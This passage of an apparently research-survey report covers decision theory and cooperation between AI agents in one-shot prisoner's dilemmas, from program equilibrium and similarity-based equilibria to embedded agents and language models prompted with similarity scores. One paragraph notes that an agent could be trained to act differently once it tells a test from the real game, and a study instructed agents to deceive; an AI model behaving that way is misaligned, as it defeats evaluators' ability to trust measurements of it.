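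This reasoning requires no evidential link between the owners. They can be strangers who choose independently and still end up with 2 each.

The decision theories disagree again when we ask what the programs should do, rather than their owners. Critch imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, which print their acts at the same moment, so neither printout affects the other. Someone who considered only that moment could say that a FairBot should print "defect" and collect 3. Critch replies that this outcome is logically impossible, because no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates with it. He concludes that CDT is inadequate for programs that reason about each other's code.

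For the owners, however, CDT recommends cooperation, just as it advised an agent to change its code *before* somebody copied it. FairBot itself follows a rule without comparing payoffs, so it uses neither causal nor evidential reasoning. Program equilibrium therefore shows how owners can avoid mutual defection, but not which theory is right about a copy that is still deliberating.

FairBot also doesn't need the logical arrows that FDT requires, because it never supposes that its own code has a different output. It only looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and if there is a proof, the opponent does cooperate. FairBot needs an exact copy of its own code to state what it is trying to prove, but it doesn't need to predict its own action.

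### Running or reading the opponent instead

A program can also predict its opponent by running it. If two programs do this to each other, every simulation starts another and neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. His program cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and does what the simulated opponent did. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) develops this approach further.

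When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating its opponent. Each earlier program in the chain copies that move, so the two programs always cooperate. A program that always defects gets an average of 1 + 2ε against this strategy, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if ε is below one half. This matches the condition for grim trigger in the repeated game, with 1 − ε in place of γ. Oesterheld proved a general correspondence between such programs and repeated games.

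The method works less well with more players. In a three-player game, a program that simulates both opponents starts an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations each time it runs. If ε is below one half, this average is more than one, and the number of simulations tends to grow without limit.

In practice, analysing arbitrary code has been difficult. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament between programs that received each other's source code. Analysis worked so poorly that the top three programs were ones that ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

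Language models can now do some of this reading. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on strategies that used randomness.

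To support cooperation in a single round, a reader must be right more than three-quarters of the time. Suppose a program cooperates whenever its reader predicts that the opponent will, and the reader is right with probability *a* whichever act the opponent chooses. The opponent then gets 2*a* for cooperating and 1 + 2(1 − *a*) for defecting, so cooperating is better if *a* is above 3/4. EDT had the same threshold for the probability of a match, but here the opponent's act causes the prediction, so CDT gives the same threshold too. Both of o4-mini's scores are above 75 percent, but nobody wrote the strategies in the test to fool a language model, as a rival owner might.

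Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the agents wrote new programs after seeing the opponent's previous one, and the programs then played ten rounds. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage. Later, the agents mostly adapted to how earlier games had gone, and many settled on variants of tit for tat, which repeats the opponent's last move.

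The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoffs without deception and others to deceive when it helped. In a model where more successful types become more common, a population of either type could be stable. The experiment provides little evidence about one-shot games, because agents playing ten rounds can cooperate without reading each other's code.

Glass used strategies written in ordinary prose instead of code. One player, the dictator, either splits an endowment of 60 equally or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' strategies and works out which choice the dictator's strategy requires. A single round is not a prisoner's dilemma, but each pair of strategies plays twice, with the roles reversed. A player's total payoffs over the two rounds have the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma: 7.55 for keeping everything when the opponent shares, 6.87 if both share, 4.11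 if both keep everything, and 3.43 for sharing when the opponent keeps everything.

Mirror, which shares only with strategies that would share with it, won among nine strategies. Always taking came last. Mirror resembles FairBot but has no proof search, so when two Mirrors meet, their instructions allow them either to both share or to both take. Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing. Two other models judged all 81 pairings again and agreed with it on 79 and 78 of them. Claude was interpreting other people's strategies and had nothing of its own at stake, so its choice is not evidence of how it would play for itself.

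### Policies that see only how much they differ

Most AI agents are neural networks, which are impractical to inspect completely because a network that reads another network's weights needs an input at least as large as that network. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) ask how much cooperation is possible if each agent learns only one number, a noisy measure of how differently the two policies make this decision. A trusted mediator might supply this measure, or the agents might be able to see that they came from the same code base.

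In the paper's simplest example, each owner submits a policy defined by a threshold, θ. Each policy observes the difference between the two thresholds plus noise, |θ₁ − θ₂| + Z, and cooperates if this value is at most its own θ. Otherwise it defects. The noise Z is drawn separately for each player, uniformly between 0 and 1.

If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the true difference is 1/4. The first policy cooperates if 1/4 + Z is at most 1/2, that is, if Z is at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4. The second cooperates if 1/4 + Z is at most 3/4, which has probability 1/2. With the payoffs used here, the first policy's owner averages 1.75 and the second's averages 1.

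If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the true difference is 0 and the noise can't push the observed difference above 1, so both policies always cooperate. The following table shows what happens if one owner lowers its threshold while the other keeps a threshold of 1. The last column gives the payoff in the game Oesterheld and colleagues use to illustrate the equilibrium, where cooperating gives the other player 3 instead of 2.

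| Own threshold | Chance of cooperating | Other's chance of cooperating | Own payoff | Own payoff, more generous game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 25% | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

An owner that lowers its threshold defects more often, but it also makes the policies less alike, so its opponent defects more often too. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help, since it increases the difference without making the owner's policy defect. Both owners choosing a threshold of 1 is therefore an equilibrium. With the payoffs in this report's examples, this equilibrium is weak, because an owner can lower its threshold as far as 0.5 without losing anything. In the more generous game, any change of threshold makes the owner worse off.

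Other equilibria are less cooperative. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, and so is any pair of thresholds at or below 0, where both policies always defect. The equilibria also depend on the type of noise. If the noise is normally distributed and the payoff for mutual cooperation is 2, the equilibria are the shared thresholds at or below the centre of the distribution, so the policies cooperate at most half of the time.

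As with source code, each owner's choice of policy affects the opponent's action, here through the difference signal. CDT can therefore recommend submitting a cooperative policy. The policy doesn't need its own code or a prediction of its own action as input, because the number it receives already measures how much the two policies differ.

### What a single number can support

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, a result that describes which outcomes can occur in equilibrium. Some measure of difference makes an outcome an equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to hold its payoff down. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, that minimum is an average payoff of 1. A single number measuring how different the agents are can therefore support the same outcomes as full access to source code.

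The proof uses a very crude signal, which is 0 if the owners submit exactly the intended pair of policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its part of the intended outcome when the signal is 0 and punishes the other player when it is 1. This is close to CliqueBot's test, except that something outside the agents performs it.

Such a signal can support unequal outcomes. In one equilibrium, the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates two-thirds of the time, so their average payoffs are 1.33 and 2.33. It is hard to call this signal a measure of similarity, because its value for two copies of the first player's policy indicates a large difference.

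A second theorem rules out such outcomes under more natural conditions. The measure must treat the players alike, be lowest between copies, and give little information when it is high. The theorem covers symmetric games in which each player's act adds a fixed amount to each payoff, including this prisoner's dilemma. Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff unless another equilibrium is better for one of them and no worse for the other. This is an advantage over full transparency, which allows so many equilibria that the players may struggle to settle on one.

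### Can networks learn it?

A threshold is easy to choose by hand. To see whether neural networks could learn to use a difference signal, Oesterheld and colleagues designed a more complicated one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player's act is a mathematical function. One target function represents cooperation and another represents defection, and a player cooperates more the closer its function is to the first. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The signal was the average distance between the two networks' outputs, plus noise.

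The networks took turns adjusting their weights, each to raise its own payoff against the other's current version. In 26 runs that began with random weights, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. This happens because a network gains nothing by responding to the signal if its opponent doesn't yet cooperate with similar policies. Defecting is then its best response, so neither network benefits from being the first to respond.

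The researchers therefore pretrained each network separately to do well both against a copy of itself and against a randomly generated network. All of them learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to move towards defecting as it grew. The pairs then took turns learning as before, and in 26 of 28 runs they settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, or 56 percent of the way from full defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by an average of only 0.04, in line with the theorem about equal payoffs.

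Changing a network's weights during pretraining also changes its copy's weights, much as changing a decision function's output in FDT changes what every copy does. When the networks later take turns training, the opponent's weights stay fixed, and the difference signal is the only remaining reason to cooperate. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining but quickly lost some of that cooperation in the second phase. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a network that learns to tell copies from random networks may still fail to recognise a trained opponent that defects. A learning method that accounts for how the opponent learns also found cooperative equilibria, but less reliably.

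Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, found a similar problem in a setting where behaviour depends directly on both players' parameters. Each player chooses a number, and its probability of cooperating rises with its own number plus γ times the opponent's (this γ is unrelated to the weight on future rounds). Starting from the midpoint, a small increase in a player's number raises its own probability of cooperating by *x* and its opponent's by γ*x*. The first change lowers the player's expected payoff by *x* and the second raises it by 2γ*x*, so a selfish learner moves towards cooperation if γ is above 1/2. The paper's general formula gives the same threshold for these payoffs.

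The researchers then replaced the fixed rule with a small neural network that could learn how strongly to respond to each number. It reached cooperation when they initialized it above the threshold, but not reliably when it initially responded to neither number. In both studies, networks could represent the cooperative solution but needed help to learn it. The version with a fixed γ also leaves out part of the problem, because an owner can't submit a policy that ignores its opponent.

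### From toy programs to large networks

Source code describes a program exactly, and it is possible to prove what simple programs like FairBot will do. A network's weights, together with the program that runs them, are just as exact. In principle, running a deterministic network on a known input proves what it outputs for that input. But if each network's input includes the other's weights, and each tries to run the other, they face the same endless regress as programs that simulate each other. There is no shorter argument, like the one for two FairBots, that predicts a large network's choice without running it. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their toy programs and such networks, and expect research on networks' internal workings to help close it.

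They also tested whether cooperation needs complete information. Each of eight programs received a probability distribution over which program it faced. It cooperated if the probability of facing a program it would cooperate with under full information was high enough. The payoffs were 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone.

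When programs required a probability of at least 50 percent, full cooperation became an equilibrium once a signal based on behaviour removed 14 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. A signal based on code similarity had to remove only 7 percent. When programs required 80 percent, a behavioural signal had to remove 48 percent. Only programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These figures depend on an assumption about two matchups, and the open question on failed searches leaves that assumption unsettled. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supported full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

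How much agents learn about each other matters less than whether they learn what the other will do in the game. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each owner can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the original game, which here means mutual defection. A similarity score based on test questions has this weakness if an agent can tell the test from the real game, because its owner could train it to act differently only in the real game. Comparing weights could also mislead, since a small amount of fine-tuning might change whether an agent cooperates. Kundu and colleagues give similarity scores to language models that were not trained to use them. An owner who relied on such scores would need to know that a high score means the agents are similar in how they choose between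 cooperating and defecting.

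## Agents that predict their own actions along with the world

Agents can learn how alike they are from a similarity score, but an agent could also infer this from its own and its opponent's past actions. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues show how agents that predict their own actions along with everything else can do this. When such an agent takes an action, its beliefs about other agents can change.

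### Beliefs about whole universes

A standard Bayesian learning agent starts with a list of possible environments and a probability for each. It acts, observes what happens, and shifts probability towards the environments that best predicted the observation. Meulemans and colleagues call this agent *decoupled*, because its own policy isn't part of any environment on the list. It may have a model of its own behaviour, but what it learns about itself doesn't change its beliefs about its environment.

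An *embedded Bayesian agent* has a list of possible *universes* instead. Each universe contains a policy for the agent and everything around the agent, including other agents and the way they learn. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It averages over the universes to predict its own next act, and to predict what it will observe after each act it might take.
2. It plans, using the second set of predictions to find the act with the best expected results.
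3. It takes that act and observes what happens.
4. It updates its probabilities for the universes on both the observation and its own act.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players still choose independently within each universe, given what has happened so far. The agent believes their actions are correlated only because it doesn't know which universe it is in. If both players have the same policy in the most likely universes, the agent's own cooperation is evidence that it is in a universe where both cooperate.

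### One model, two ways to plan

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its opponent runs the same deterministic policy, and a 40 percent chance that the opponent's policy is unrelated. It considers any policy, including its own, equally likely to cooperate or defect. Its joint predictions are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 40% | 10% |
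| **Agent defects** | 10% | 40% |

The other agent cooperates with probability 0.8 given that the agent cooperates, and with probability 0.2 given that the agent defects, so the difference, Δ, is 0.6. Cooperating has an expected value of 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so the agent cooperates.

The same table also supports defecting. The other player cooperates with probability 0.5 overall. An agent that uses this number for both acts values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2.

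Meulemans and colleagues describe both ways of planning. The first conditions on the act, which is EDT applied step by step. The second treats the act as an intervention and changes the agent's beliefs about universes only when the agent observes something, which is CDT. They build their theory on the first because it makes possible some forms of cooperation that CDT rules out, and because it fits current predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. They leave out FDT because it is hard to formalise in their setting.

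### How two copies can discover that they are copies

In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each round is therefore a one-shot game, except that the agents remember earlier rounds. They don't know that they are identical. Each initially assigns probability α to the other running the same policy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from a list of deterministic policies.

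If α is above 1/2, both cooperate from the start. Otherwise both defect at first, but every round of matching acts is evidence that they are the same. Let *m* be the probability that a policy drawn from the list would have defected in every round so far against an opponent that also defected. A twin would have matched the agent's defections for certain, and an unrelated opponent with probability *m*. By Bayes' rule, the agent's probability that it faces a twin is now:

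*s* = α / (α + (1 − α)*m*)

Δ equals *s*, so the agent cooperates once *s* is above 1/2. FDT has the same threshold, but here the agent calculates *s* from experience. The next table uses α = 0.2 and invented values of *m*.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | *m* | *s* | Next act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

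From the fourth round on, the agents cooperate forever, because further matches only increase *s*.

Agents that start with too small an α never cooperate. α must be above 9 percent if *m* levels off at 0.1, as it does when a tenth of the policies on the list would defect forever, and above 47 percent if *m* levels off at 0.9. The threshold is higher in the second case because an agent that expects most strangers to defect learns very little from seeing its opponent defect too. Whether two copies ever cooperate therefore depends on what they believed about strangers before they met.

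### Equilibria between linked agents

The definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that the other player's choice stays fixed when an agent considers changing its own. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives to this concept for agents that believe the two choices are linked.

A *subjective embedded equilibrium* is a set of policies and beliefs in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what the agents actually do. An agent's beliefs can change with the act it considers.

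Suppose two exact copies are both certain to cooperate. Their prediction is correct, but defecting has probability zero, so the paper evaluates it with a limit, as Huttegger does. In this limit, both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, as ε shrinks to zero. For every positive ε, an agent that defects expects the other to defect too, so it expects a payoff of 1 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore a subjective embedded equilibrium, though it would not be one under a limit in which only one agent defects.

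In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents share one probability distribution, *q*, over the universes that are possible given how the agents are related, for example because a developer runs both on the same weights. When an agent considers an act it was certain not to take, it uses *q* to predict what the other would do, so the agents can't each choose their own limit.

Let *d* be the probability, according to *q*, that the other agent cooperates given that this one defects. Defecting is worth 1 + 2*d*, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if *d* is at most 1/2. For exact copies, *d* is 0, but agents needn't be alike to meet this condition. Suppose that under *q* the two acts are unrelated and each player cooperates 30 percent of the time. An agent that is sure both will cooperate expects 2. If it defected, it would conclude that it had been wrong about its universe, fall back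 on the 30 percent estimate, and expect only 1.6. The definition therefore lets unrelated agents cooperate, as long as each would take its own defection as evidence that the other will probably defect.

Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium for a *q* that holds the other players' policies fixed. The reverse is false, because mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be an embedded equilibrium but is never a Nash equilibrium or a *correlated equilibrium*. In this older concept, players follow signals from a common source, as drivers follow traffic lights, but a player that ignores its signal still expects the others to obey theirs.

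The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already proposed equilibria in which the players' acts are linked. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), he set out to show that cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be rational. A *dependency equilibrium* is a joint probability distribution over the players' acts in which every act with positive probability is at least as good for its player as any alternative, given what each act indicates about the other players' acts. The definition again uses limits to handle acts with probability zero.

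With the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both dependency equilibria. So is a distribution where each player cooperates half the time and both choose the same act 75 percent of the time, because cooperating and defecting then have the same expected payoff, 1.5. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) found that mutual cooperation is the best of these equilibria for the players.

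Spohn and Radzvilas, in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, argue that Nash equilibria differ from dependency equilibria in assuming that neither player's choice is evidence about the other's. Game theorists infer this from the lack of causal influence between the choices. Spohn's defence of dependency equilibria allows for causal links between the players' decision processes. Meulemans and colleagues require only a common cause, such as shared training, and an agent that is unsure what the common cause produced. They also explain how agents can learn linked beliefs instead of starting with exactly the right ones.

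### The grain of truth

An agent can't learn that it is in a universe it has ruled out. Its beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if it assigns the actual universe a positive probability. More exactly, for some constant *C* > 0, the agent must assign every possible history at least *C* times its true probability.

With a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities, even if the other agents keep learning and changing, because their learning is part of the universe. The agent's total error is also limited. For example, if it initially gives the true universe a probability of one in a thousand, its expected surprise over the whole future is at most about ten bits more than that of a predictor that knew the true universe from the start.

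Meulemans and colleagues use this to prove their main convergence theorem, which concerns an infinitely repeated game in which all agents see every action. If each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth and don't rule out any history, and each agent uses EDT to choose its best policy, then the agents eventually get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also all have the same beliefs, their play approaches an embedded equilibrium. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the corresponding theorem in 1993 for decoupled agents, whose play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

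The condition is hard to meet when agents model each other. Suppose agent 1's list doesn't include agent 2's policy. Adding it changes agent 1's beliefs and therefore its policy, which may now be missing from agent 2's list. Adding the new policy to that list changes agent 2's policy, and so on. Each list must contain the policies that agents with such lists will follow.

Marcus Hutter described AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate. But no program can compute what AIXI itself does, so those environments don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

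*Reflective oracles*, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, solve the problem in theory. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability above one half?" If a program asks this about itself and then does the opposite of the answer, neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half, and in this case answering at random makes it exactly one half. An agent with such an oracle can have a list that includes universes with other agents like itself. Meulemans and colleagues extend this method to embedded agents. They also prove that there is an alternative, a universal predictor that can reason about programs that use it.

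Such an agent still needs a starting probability for each universe. The paper uses a *Solomonoff prior*, which gives higher probability to universes generated by shorter programs. Describing two identical agents takes roughly half as much code as describing two different agents of the same complexity, so this prior favours universes with copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, with this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

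"Some information" may be too little to support cooperation, which requires Δ to be above 1/2. The paper gives examples where strongly linked beliefs lead to exactly the same predictions as unlinked ones. Any one universe with copies is far more likely than any one universe with a particular pair of different agents, but there are many more universes with different agents. How the total probabilities of the two kinds compare depends on the details of the prior.

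### What a real network lacks

No network has a reflective oracle. A program can approximate some reflective oracles by giving answers that eventually settle on the right one, but the program can't determine when they have settled. A trained network also has no explicit list of universes, and nothing guarantees that its predictions contain a grain of truth about itself and others like it.

Most language-model agents don't use their predictions to plan either. Developers first train a model to predict text, which gives it a joint model of acts and observations. But as Meulemans and colleagues point out, developers then use that model only as the starting point for reinforcement learning, which makes acts that worked well in the past more frequent. An embedded agent would instead keep predicting and choose the act with the best predicted future.

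The ideal agent plans infinitely far ahead. The paper also describes an agent that needs less computation because it plans only one step ahead and uses its prediction of its own behaviour for every later step. As it learns to predict the actions it chose by planning, each new plan in effect looks one step further. The proof that this agent does as well as one with unlimited planning requires an extra condition, which the Solomonoff prior does not satisfy. An agent that explicitly plans further ahead as time goes on does not need this condition.

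False beliefs can also persist because agents never test them. An agent that doesn't know how the environment assigns rewards may believe that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, so it never changes and never finds out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this more general setting, *any* set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. So even if we know that agents will reach such an equilibrium, we can't tell whether they will cooperate unless we also know what they believe about actions they never try.

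### Cooperation among foundation models

Foundation models, such as language models, are large networks trained on broad data. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) had agents built on such models play simplified social dilemmas. When the agents chose their actions by optimal planning, they consistently converged on stable cooperation, although classical game theory predicts mutual defection. The paper's explanation, based on the theory of embedded agents, is that an agent infers whether its partner behaves as it does and, if so, treats its own deliberation while planning as evidence about the partner's decision.

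Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in single-shot social dilemmas, where recent models consistently defected, with or without reasoning enabled. Planning might explain the difference, because a model that is just asked for a move can answer without comparing what it predicts after cooperating with what it predicts after defecting.

Stable cooperation is not enough to show that agents are inferring similarity. The 2025 paper includes a decoupled agent that assigns some probability to its environment copying its actions. This agent starts cooperating under the same condition on α as the embedded agent, but because it falsely believes that its own action causes the other to cooperate. Agents that take account of how their partners learn can also cooperate by shaping that learning, which is a real causal influence. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show that sequence models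 can learn to take account of a partner's learning from the history of play alone, without built-in assumptions about how the partner learns.

Varying how closely the partner's policy tracks the agent's own can help separate these explanations. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, covers more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. This supports the idea that models respond to an expected correlation between policies rather than to the partner's identity itself.

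### Does joint prediction justify evidential choice?

Joint prediction explains where an evidential link could come from and how an agent could learn its size, but it doesn't show that the agent should act on the link. In the 60 percent example, the agent could plan in two ways from the same predictions, and its designer chooses which one it uses.

The paper's reasons for conditioning on the act are that it leads to cooperation and that it suits current predictive models. Neither settles whether agents should do so. The first is a version of the argument that evidential agents end up richer, which causal theorists have already answered. As for the second, a designer whose model supplies only conditional probabilities may get an evidential agent by default, but this doesn't make the agent's choices rational.

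Accurate prediction doesn't favour EDT either. The theorem that predictions converge applies to any policy, as long as the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the universe where it follows that policy. Two copies that plan causally could therefore come to correctly predict mutual defection, which gives them 1 each. Two copies that use EDT can also predict correctly while cooperating and getting 2 each.

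Meulemans and colleagues describe embedded agents as acting "as if their actions decide which universe they live in", although the universe is predetermined. A causal theorist would call this "managing the news", meaning choosing an act because it is evidence of a good outcome, even if it does not cause one. The theory is stronger as a description of how agents choose than as an account of how they should. An agent that plans by using a joint model of its actions and the world to predict what tends to follow each act will choose as EDT recommends, whether or not that choice is rational.

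### Can an agent that predicts itself well still learn from its acts?

An embedded agent predicts its own behaviour better as it gains experience. Once it is nearly certain that it will cooperate, it gets almost no new information from cooperating, including about what the other agent will do. This looks like the tickle defence, in which an agent's self-knowledge removes the evidential link between its choice and the state of the world.

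In the example of the two copies, however, the link remains. Δ equals *s*, the probability that the other agent is a twin, no matter how confident the agent is about its own next act. The agent's list contains only deterministic policies, so if it defected unexpectedly, it would have to conclude that it had been wrong about its policy, and a twin would have the same policy.

Private randomness changes this. Suppose two agents know that they run the same program, and think there is a 95 percent chance that it cooperates and a 5 percent chance that it defects. Each agent also has an independent 1 percent chance of doing the opposite by mistake. In the first round, an agent that defected would probably have the defecting program, so the other would probably defect too. The expected payoff is 1.98 for cooperating and 1.34 for defecting, so both agents cooperate.

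After seeing this, each agent puts the chance of the defecting program at about 0.0005 percent. If an agent defected now, a slip would be the more likely explanation, and the other agent would almost certainly still cooperate. Defecting is worth 2.98 and cooperating 1.98, so both defect. Mutual defection then brings back the 5 percent doubt, and both cooperate again. Unless one of them slips, they alternate forever. Their list didn't include a program that alternates, so their beliefs lack a grain of truth and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

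A longer list would not preserve cooperation if slips really occur at random. Each agent then has a real chance of taking either action, so an agent whose predictions converge must learn what the other does after each one. In the true universe the two agents' slips are unrelated, so Δ falls to zero and EDT recommends defecting. A language model's random sampling can produce such unrelated slips. Running two copies without random sampling, or giving both the same random numbers, would prevent them.

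## Language models told how similar their opponent is

An embedded agent has to work out from experience whether its opponent behaves as it does. Researchers can give a language model this information in the prompt. Several models that otherwise always defect will cooperate if the prompt gives a high enough similarity score. However, some of them also cooperate when the score comes from random coin tosses.

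### Play without a similarity score

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play four one-shot dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. They prompted each model to maximise its own points. The recent models defected, in most cases 100 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It sometimes identified the dominant act but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". When the researchers simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common, GPT-4o disappeared.

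*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates pool ten games, only four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the models had the history of earlier rounds, so cooperating early could improve a model's results in later rounds. Affonso's prompt contained the rules, the history and a request for a choice, whereas CoopEval's also included a goal for the models.

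The opponents differed too. Nine of Affonso's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, so their cooperation rates depend partly on which strategies Affonso chose.

The next table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the first round and the last two.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
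| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in every first round in Affonso's study but defected in CoopEval's one-shot games. The last of the ten rounds is the most like a one-shot game, but the players have a history by then. Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. Opus's cooperation in the last round may have been a response to the previous round, so it doesn't show how Opus would treat an opponent it had no history with.

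Small changes to a repeated game can also affect how much models cooperate. *More at Stake* (2026) varied the size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when prompted with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more with the cooperative persona. The paper concludes that a model's cooperation rate is not a fixed trait.

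### Adding a score to the prompt

Kundu and colleagues used CoopEval's one-shot game and added a statement about how similar the opponent is to the model. Recent models defect in this game without such a statement, so any cooperation is probably a response to it.

The prompt labels the acts A0 and A1 instead of "cooperate" and "defect", lists the payoffs and tells the model to maximise its total points. It then says that "the other agent's decision-making is X% similar to yours", where similarity measures how alike the two agents "reason and come to conclusions when facing the same strategic problem". It also says that each agent is independently trying to maximise its own points and that the other agent has the same information.

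An earlier version of the prompt said only that the model was X percent similar to its opponent. Some models took this to mean a general likeness in style or values, while others took it as the chance that the two answers were correlated or came from the same distribution. The researchers rewrote the prompt until most models understood the similarity to be about decision-making.

Each model gives a probability for each act, and the game uses these to draw each player's act separately. A model can guarantee an act by giving it a probability of 100 percent. However, the text a model writes before answering varies from run to run, so two copies can submit different probabilities.

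The researchers tested nine models at similarity scores from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10, and collected ten answers from each model at each score. They also tried leaving similarity out of the prompt, and telling the models that a score existed but was unavailable.

| Model | Response as the score rose from 0 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from always defecting to always cooperating |
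| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Made the same change more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also went from always defecting to always cooperating |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, then fell back to zero |
| GPT-4o | Chose at random throughout, cooperating slightly more at higher scores |

The six models in the first three rows began cooperating every time at scores between 60 and 80 percent. The rates are rough because each comes from only ten answers. Claude's 70 percent, for example, has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The researchers chose most of the models partly for their low cost, so stronger models may respond differently.

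Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. They had no number to calculate with, so being told that somebody had assessed their similarity was enough to affect them.

### The reasons models give

Kundu and colleagues had another language model check each written chain of reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising the model's own payoff was an important consideration for every model at every score, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments, which start from the likelihood that both players will decide alike, became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96 percent of answers. If the written reasoning reflects how the models chose, they cooperated because they expected to earn more, not out of kindness towards a similar agent.

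The researchers also read some of the answers. GPT 5.4 mini defected even when the similarity score was 100 percent. It compared the payoffs for each act the other player might choose, found that defecting was better in both cases, and concluded that two players who reason alike would both defect. This reasoning resembles Nozick's objection to superrationality.

Other answers treated the score as the probability that the other player would follow the model's reasoning, but they differed on what the other player would do otherwise. Most assumed that the other player would choose independently, usually to defect. In one of these answers, Qwen defected at a score of 40 percent because it calculated that cooperating was worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and defecting was worth 1.

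A few answers instead treated the remaining probability as the chance that the other player would do the opposite. Claude did this at a similarity score of 80 percent. Cooperating was then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting was worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so Claude cooperated.

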